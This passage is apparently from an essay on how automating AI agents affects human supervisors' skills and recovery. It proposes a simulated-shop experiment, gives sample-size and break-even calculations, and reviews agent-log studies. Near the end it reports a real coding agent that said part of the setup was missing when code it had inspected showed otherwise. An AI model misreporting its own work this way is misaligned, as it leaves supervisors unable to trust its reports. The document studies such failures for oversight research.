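The experiment measured everyone's ability at the start, which makes it more convincing than a comparison of users and non-users alone. But people chose whether to ask for help, and those who found the puzzles hard or dull may have asked more and also learned less. The experiment also measured short-term learning by beginners at a new task, so it doesn't show whether an engineer with ten years of experience would forget what they already know.

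*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why there is so little long-term evidence. Controlled experiments can measure whether people learn, but only in small groups. Usage records cover huge numbers of people, but they show people using skills they already have, not whether they are forming new ones. The paper adds that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

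*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers looked for signs in users' records that AI was doing the practice for them. Users whose records showed stronger signs of this improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics.

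Among newer users who reached the collegiate contest, those who had shifted more towards AI-like practice performed better without AI. The researchers think the contest selects people who learned from AI and screens out those who let it do the practice for them. If so, the effect on skill depends more on how people use the tool than on how much it can do, and two engineers with the same agent could end up with very different skills.

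The study is observational, so people who were losing interest in programming may have both practised less themselves and improved more slowly. Codeforces also doesn't enforce any limit on AI use, so it is hard to know how much of a user's record is their own work. Writing contest solutions also differs from supervising an agent. A supervisor who stops writing code may still get plenty of practice at judging it, and none of these studies measured whether that practice makes up for the loss.

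## What would count as a test

No single study has varied how much an agent does, made the agent fail and measured what people understood. The failing ordering site would make a workable test. Participants would play the on-call engineer for a simulated shop and deal with a series of faults over several sessions. They would also have other work, such as reviewing code, because a real supervisor rarely watches an agent all night.

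### Five groups and one shop

Researchers would randomly assign people to one of five groups. The last column shows the level of automation at each of the four stages, from 0 (manual) to 2 (high).

| Group | What happens when the site fails | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The engineer has the logs, graphs and commands, but no agent | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Diagnosing | The agent names one cause | (2, 2, 0, 0) |
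| Recommending | The agent names one cause and one fix, and the engineer applies the fix | (2, 2, 2, 0) |
| Veto | The agent announces the fix and applies it after a delay unless the engineer stops it | (2, 2, 2, 1) |
| Reporting | The agent applies the fix at once and reports afterwards | (2, 2, 2, 2) |

Each row ranks above the one before it because at least one number rises and none falls. The veto agent gets a 1 for the last stage because the engineer can still prevent the action, whereas with the reporting agent the engineer can only respond after the agent has acted.

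From the diagnosing agent down, each step changes a single number, so the step at which recovery gets worse shows which change caused the harm. A drop between the diagnosing and recommending groups would mean that handing over the choice of fix makes people worse at recovering. A drop only between the recommending and veto groups would mean that handing over the execution does, as the 2012 life-support experiment suggested, though it had only 14 students per group.

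The veto group should be under the same time pressure as the other groups. In the earlier experiment where people recovered better after using the most automated aid, that aid carried out the repair unless the operator objected within a fixed period, so time pressure differed between the aids, as Manzey and colleagues note. For the shop experiment, a pilot study could time how long people take to check a diagnosis thoroughly. The veto agent would then wait at least that long, and every group would have the same deadline for each fault.

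Each step up in automation also has to make routine work easier, or there is no benefit to weigh against the harm. In the 2012 experiment, a recommendation alone saved students no time in identifying a fault. They took about 28 seconds with either the diagnosing or the recommending aid, and 21 seconds with the one that carried out repairs. The pilot study should therefore confirm that each agent saves the engineer some minutes on ordinary faults.

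### The same mistakes for every agent

A fault in the shop's site counts as routine as long as the agent handles it correctly. A test of the lumberjack effect requires the agent itself to fail, which didn't happen in the nuclear experiment with the stuck valve. The mistake also has to be the same in every group. If the reporting agent made subtle errors and the diagnosing agent made obvious ones, that could explain any difference in who noticed them.

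The test can use the same wrong diagnosis for all four agents. The database disk is full, but each agent finds high memory use and blames that. The recommending agent also advises a restart, the veto agent announces one, and the reporting agent restarts the server and reports that the site is working. In the simulation, a restart would stop the errors for ten minutes regardless of who ran it, so no group would get a better clue than another. The manual group would face the same full disk without any misleading advice, so its results would show how hard the fault is to diagnose unaided.

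An agent can also find the right cause and choose a bad fix, such as deleting old order records to free space on a full disk. The diagnosing agent doesn't choose fixes, so this error can be compared only across the other three. The error is still worth including because the air traffic control results in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) depended on whether the simpler aid failed along with the more advanced one. An agent that wrongly diagnoses a memory problem and restarts the server gets both the diagnosis and the fix wrong, while one that deletes the records still leaves the engineer a correct diagnosis to work from. A study that planted only one of these errors might get a result that doesn't hold for the other.

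For some participants, the agent should also go offline in the middle of a fault, to measure return-to-manual performance. The students in the 2012 study went back to manual work at the start of a new block, after a short break, which is an easier test than losing an agent while customers can't order.

The difficulty of checking an error also matters. In the 2012 experiment, students with different aids checked simple and moderately complex faults about equally thoroughly. They could confirm the most complex faults only by intervening in the system, and students whose aid carried out the repairs tended to skip that step. A new experiment might miss this difference if the engineer could spot the full disk at a glance on one graph. The graph could instead show average use across several disks, so that the engineer has to run a command to find the full one.

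The experimenter should score noticing the mistake separately from repairing the damage, because a person who misses the error could still be good at repairing it. The simplest way is to set a time limit, say two simulated hours. The experimenter would record whether each person had noticed by then that the agent was wrong, tell those who hadn't, and time everyone's repair from the moment they knew. Repair times would have to be compared cautiously, because people who noticed without help would already have learned something about the fault, and the damage may have grown by the time the others were told.

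### Asking before anyone knows

To check whether lost awareness explains poor recovery, researchers have to measure awareness before the supervisor discovers the failure. An engineer who has just discovered a full disk will know how full it is, even if they weren't tracking disk usage before.

Researchers could pause the simulation shortly before the failure and ask supervisors how full the database disk is, what the agent last changed and what will happen to the site in the next hour. These questions cover Endsley's three levels of awareness, as well as the current values that Wickens and colleagues found missing from the nuclear experiment.

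Asking people about the disk also hints that they should look at it. To weaken the hint, the researchers would ask the question along with a dozen others at several earlier pauses, when nothing was wrong. They would also ask a random quarter of each group no questions. If those people noticed the failure less often than the rest, the questions had been helping the others notice it.

Software can record which logs people open, and the 2012 results suggest it should also record how long they spend on each one. Students who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent about as long per reading as they did on ordinary faults. The two groups had spent similar amounts of time while the aid was still right, so their routine checking did not predict who would miss the error.

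### One first failure per person

Researchers learn the most from the first failure because it is the only one that a person meets without having seen the agent fail. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) pooled 26 studies of how pilots respond to unexpected events, such as an aircraft on the runway or an invalid instruction from air traffic control. Pilots missed 48% of first events and 29% of later ones. A pilot who expected any of these events and looked in the right place would have seen it.

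Pilots missed 50% of first events and 23% of later ones when the events happened outside the window, but 41% of both when they happened inside the cockpit. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots already expect problems on their instruments from real flying, so the first one in a simulator was less of a surprise. Most of these events weren't failures of automation that the pilots were supervising, and the studies differed in many ways, so the percentages may not apply to people supervising agents.

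Averaging several failures would be a mistake because it would hide the higher miss rate for the first. At these rates, pilots who each faced one first event and four later ones would miss about 33% on average, compared with 48% for first events alone. Researchers can plant more failures after the first, but should report them separately because the supervisors have by then had a warning.

What people have heard about an agent can also affect how surprised they are when it fails. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) set out to test how the reliability people expect, rather than experience, affects their chances of detecting one failure. In the shop experiment, everyone should therefore read the same description of the agent's reliability and see it succeed the same number of times before it fails. The students in 2012 had seen 18 correct diagnoses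 before the failure, while an engineer may have seen months of them. Participants would also have to agree in advance that the researchers may withhold the study's purpose, because someone who knows it is about agent errors will look for them.

A test that relies on first failures gets only one yes-or-no result from each person. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues note in *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen* that simulator studies may use only eight to ten pilots, which is often sufficient to evaluate routine performance but not the response to unexpected events.

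The number of people needed follows from the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. Suppose 70% of people notice the wrong diagnosis with the recommending agent and 50% with the reporting agent. The usual approximation for the size of each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)²

n = 7.84 × 0.46 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 90

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The second bracket measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance in the two groups. The last term is the square of the difference, so the number of people needed rises quickly as the difference shrinks. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% takes about 350 people per group.

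With 14 people per group, as in the 2012 experiment, a study has only about a 20% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50%. It could reliably detect only a much larger fall, from 70% to about 23%. This is one reason to be careful with the finding that similar numbers of students followed the wrong diagnosis with each of the three aids.

Five groups of 90 make 450 people. Testing each of the three steps between neighbouring agents creates three chances of a false positive, and a standard correction for that raises the number needed to about 120 per group.

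The outage, in which people lose the agent altogether, has to be tested on different participants, because it would not be a first failure for anyone who had already caught a wrong diagnosis. This part of the experiment needs fewer people because repair time in minutes provides more information than a yes-or-no outcome. About 63 per group would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation.

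The experiment should include novices and experts. Novices could be computer science students who have learned to run the site by hand and passed a test on it. Experts should be engineers who have been on call for similar sites and have repaired full disks without an agent, not just people with general computer experience.

To show that expertise protects people, the researchers have to test whether the change among novices differs from the change among experts. If they test each group separately and only novices get significantly worse, the result for experts might just have missed significance. Comparing the two changes takes more people. If detection falls from 70% to 50% among novices and stays at 70% among experts, the study needs about 170 people in each of four groups, which means about 340 experts. To keep the cost down, it could give experts only the recommending and reporting agents.

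### How large an effect would matter

A statistically significant drop doesn't mean that a company should use less automation. A slightly worse recovery from rare failures may be a fair price for saving time every day. More automation pays if:

p ÷ (1 − p) < routine gain ÷ added loss per failure

Here p is the probability that the agent fails on a task. The routine gain is the time the more automated agent saves over the less automated one when it succeeds. The added loss is the extra time lost to a failure because the agent was more automated. The rule assumes that both agents fail equally often.

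If the reporting agent saves 20 minutes per task but each failure takes 10 extra hours, or 600 minutes, the right-hand side is 20 ÷ 600, or one thirtieth. The agent breaks even when it fails on one task in 31, or about 3.2%. If each failure takes 100 extra hours, it breaks even at one task in 301, or about 0.33%.

If an agent saves 20 minutes on each task it completes and each failure takes 10 extra hours, then over 1,000 tasks an agent that fails on 2% of them saves about 327 hours and loses 200. At a failure rate of 5%, it saves about 317 hours and loses 500.

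The time lost to unnoticed failures links these figures to the experiment. If an unnoticed failure wastes 50 more hours than one the engineer catches, a fall in detection from 70% to 50% adds an average of 10 hours per failure (0.2 × 50). With a difference of 500 hours, the same fall adds 100 hours.

An experiment with 90 people per group could therefore be large enough for one company and far too small for another. If an agent fails on 1% of tasks and saves 20 minutes on each of the others, it breaks even when each failure takes up an extra 33 hours. Where an unnoticed failure takes up 500 hours, a drop of 6.6 percentage points in the detection rate cancels the whole gain. An experiment would need about 800 people per group to detect a drop that small from a rate of 70%.

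The calculation leaves out false alarms. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* presents a related method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures, and it counts false alarms as well as misses. An engineer who rejects a correct fix wastes time, so the experiment should subtract that time from the routine gain. The calculation also works only for harm that people can express in hours or money. Lost orders are easy enough to convert, but no obvious number of saved minutes makes up for publishing a customer's address.

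### Why the failure rate and the loss may move together

A company could easily misuse the break-even rule by assuming that the added loss stays the same as the agent improves. If people check a reliable agent less, each failure may take longer to discover.

For example, suppose an agent saves 20 minutes per task but fails on 3% of tasks, and each failure adds 10 hours of work. It still saves slightly more time than it loses. A new version fails on only 1% of tasks, but its supervisors have stopped checking, and each failure now adds 40 hours. The agent would now have to fail on fewer than about 0.83% of tasks to save time, so the new version loses time overall even though it fails a third as often. Researchers could test whether supervisors really change this much by having some groups see a failure after five tasks and others after fifty.

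Difficult tasks can raise both the failure rate and the loss from each failure. An agent is more likely to go wrong when it moves a database than when it restarts a server, and a bad move also takes longer to repair. Multiplying the average failure rate by the average loss then understates the expected harm, because failures are more likely on the tasks where they do more damage.

Failures may also lead to further failures. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, give an example from a real coding session. The agent tried to read a file in the wrong place, although its own earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that part of the setup was missing when the code it had inspected showed otherwise. The paper builds a mathematical model of delegation in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of new ones. In simplified form:

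incident rate = baseline rate + (1 − checking effort) × fading effect of past incidents

If the baseline is 0.1 incidents per hour and an incident adds 0.3, the rate jumps to 0.4 with no checking, then gradually falls back. With half the maximum checking effort, it jumps only to 0.25. Maximum effort prevents the jump but doesn't lower the baseline of 0.1.

The supervisor in the model can direct the work with help from the AI or let the AI run autonomously. Directing the work carries a higher penalty, and each switch between modes adds another. A learning program found a policy in simulation that scored better than staying permanently in either mode. Under this policy, the supervisor tended to take control after a cluster of incidents and hand it back after a quiet period.

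The worthwhile amount of human control depended heavily on two assumptions. When runs began with the AI in control, the human was in charge 0.9% of the time if past incidents had half their standard effect, 46.4% at the standard effect, and 73.6% at 1.5 times the standard effect. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value reduced the human share from 76.0% to 13.7%. A company that didn't know both quantities fairly precisely could justify almost any amount of supervision.

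The model does not include a lumberjack effect. A person who takes over after eight hours of autonomous work incurs the same switching penalty as one who takes over after eight minutes, and then works just as well. In the model, the supervisor also learns of every incident immediately, and checking changes how often incidents happen but not how much damage each one does. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays in detection could let incidents build up before anyone takes control, but leave those delays for later work.

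The shop experiment could supply the missing measurement of how much worse people are at taking over after using each kind of agent. A larger decline wouldn't necessarily call for more human control. When the model's switching penalty went up, runs tended to stay in the mode they had started in, so the human share fell in runs that began with the AI in control and rose in those that began with the human. If taking over hurts performance, it may be better to decide who should do the task before it starts than to rely on a person taking over halfway through. But the model's penalty doesn't grow with time away from the work, so a realistic lumberjack effect could change this result.

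### What each view predicts

The claim about displays needs an extra comparison. Half of the people with the recommending agent and half of those with the reporting agent would get a screen showing a current reading for each disk and the server's record of commands, neither of which comes from the agent. The rest would have to look these up themselves. The screen removes the lumberjack effect only if it closes the gap in recovery between people with the two agents, not if it helps everyone equally.

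| View | Predicted result | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| More automation worsens recovery | Routine work speeds up from one agent to the next, while people notice fewer failures or repair them more slowly | Routine work speeds up, with strong evidence that neither noticing nor repair gets worse by an agreed amount |
| The harm begins when the agent chooses the action | The main drop comes between the diagnosing and recommending agents | Recovery holds steady there and drops once the agent applies the fix |
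| Expertise protects people | Novices get worse and experts do not | Experts get worse by about as much as novices |
| A better display removes the cost | The gap between the recommending and reporting agents closes | The gap stays about as large with the new screen |

If people recovered from both wrong diagnoses and outages as well with more automation as with less, that would be strong evidence against the lumberjack effect. If more automation worsened recovery from only one of them, the effect's supporters would have to narrow the claim to that kind of failure. The experiment would be inconclusive if more automation didn't improve routine work, because it would have failed to create the trade-off it was meant to test.

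Jamieson and Skraaning could fairly object that a simulated shop is simpler than a control room. A drop in performance among experts would refute the idea that training protects people in general, but crews with procedures and colleagues to rely on might still be protected. The two sides would therefore have to agree beforehand on who counts as an expert and how realistic the work has to be.

Showing that there is no effect takes positive evidence, such as a large Bayes factor. Suppose 63 of 90 people notice the error with the recommending agent and 63 of 90 with the reporting agent. The standard error of the difference is about 0.068. Compared with a predicted fall of 20 percentage points, the factor in favour of no fall is:

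Bayes factor = e^(0.2² ÷ (2 × 0.068²)) ≈ 75

That is strong evidence against a fall of 20 points. The same data give a factor of just under 3 against a fall of 10 points, which is hardly evidence at all. Even if the groups scored exactly the same, each would need about 190 people to push the factor above 10. Researchers who want to rule out smaller effects therefore have to plan for larger groups from the start.

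Both sides can use the break-even calculation to agree beforehand on the smallest fall they would consider important. Without that agreement, supporters can answer a null result by saying the real effect is smaller, and critics can dismiss a small effect as trivial.

### What the logs of working agents could add

Even a large experiment would last days or weeks, and participants would know that no real customers were waiting. Records from deployed agents could show how often failures happen, how long they go unnoticed and whether supervisors check less over the months. They could also supply the real costs for the break-even calculation.

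Some of this data already exists. Yan and colleagues used AgentLogs, a collection of records of coding agents' work on the code-sharing website GitHub. They identified errors in 163 sessions from five projects. In 78 sessions set aside for testing, which contained 52 incidents, a model that used earlier incidents predicted the timing of later ones better than a model that ignored them.

The analysis by Yan and colleagues doesn't show that one error caused the next, because a hard task could produce several errors independently. They describe it as exploratory, with a selected set of sessions and provisional labels. An error may also have occurred before anyone could have detected it. A test of the lumberjack effect would need to include when the supervisor noticed the error and what they did next, which is missing here.

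Comparisons based on logs can also be misleading, because engineers choose how much freedom to give an agent, and sensible engineers give it more on easy tasks. The invented figures below show how large the distortion can be.

| | Recommending agent | Reporting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hours lost per failure on easy tasks | 2 | 4 |
| Hours lost per failure on hard tasks | 20 | 40 |
| Share of failures that happen on easy tasks | 10% | 90% |
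| Average hours lost per failure | 18.2 | 7.6 |

The reporting agent doubles the loss from every kind of failure, but its average loss is less than half as large because engineers rarely use it for hard tasks. A company that compared only the averages would conclude that more automation improves recovery.

Comparing tasks of the same type would help, but engineers often know that a job is risky for reasons that aren't logged. A company could instead randomly assign whether the agent recommends its fix or applies it, at least for work that is easy to undo. Engineers' judgments of risk would then no longer affect which fixes the agent applies itself, but the results would be weak evidence about payments or deleted records, where nobody should assign the riskier agent at random.

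A change in default settings offers a weaker substitute. When Anthropic let Claude Code proceed without manual approval by default on some subscription plans, users who never change their settings got more automation without picking easy tasks for it. Researchers with access to the data could compare the change in how well those users recovered from failures with the change among similar users on plans that kept the old default. They would also have to inspect a random sample of finished tasks on both kinds of plan to find failures that nobody had noticed.
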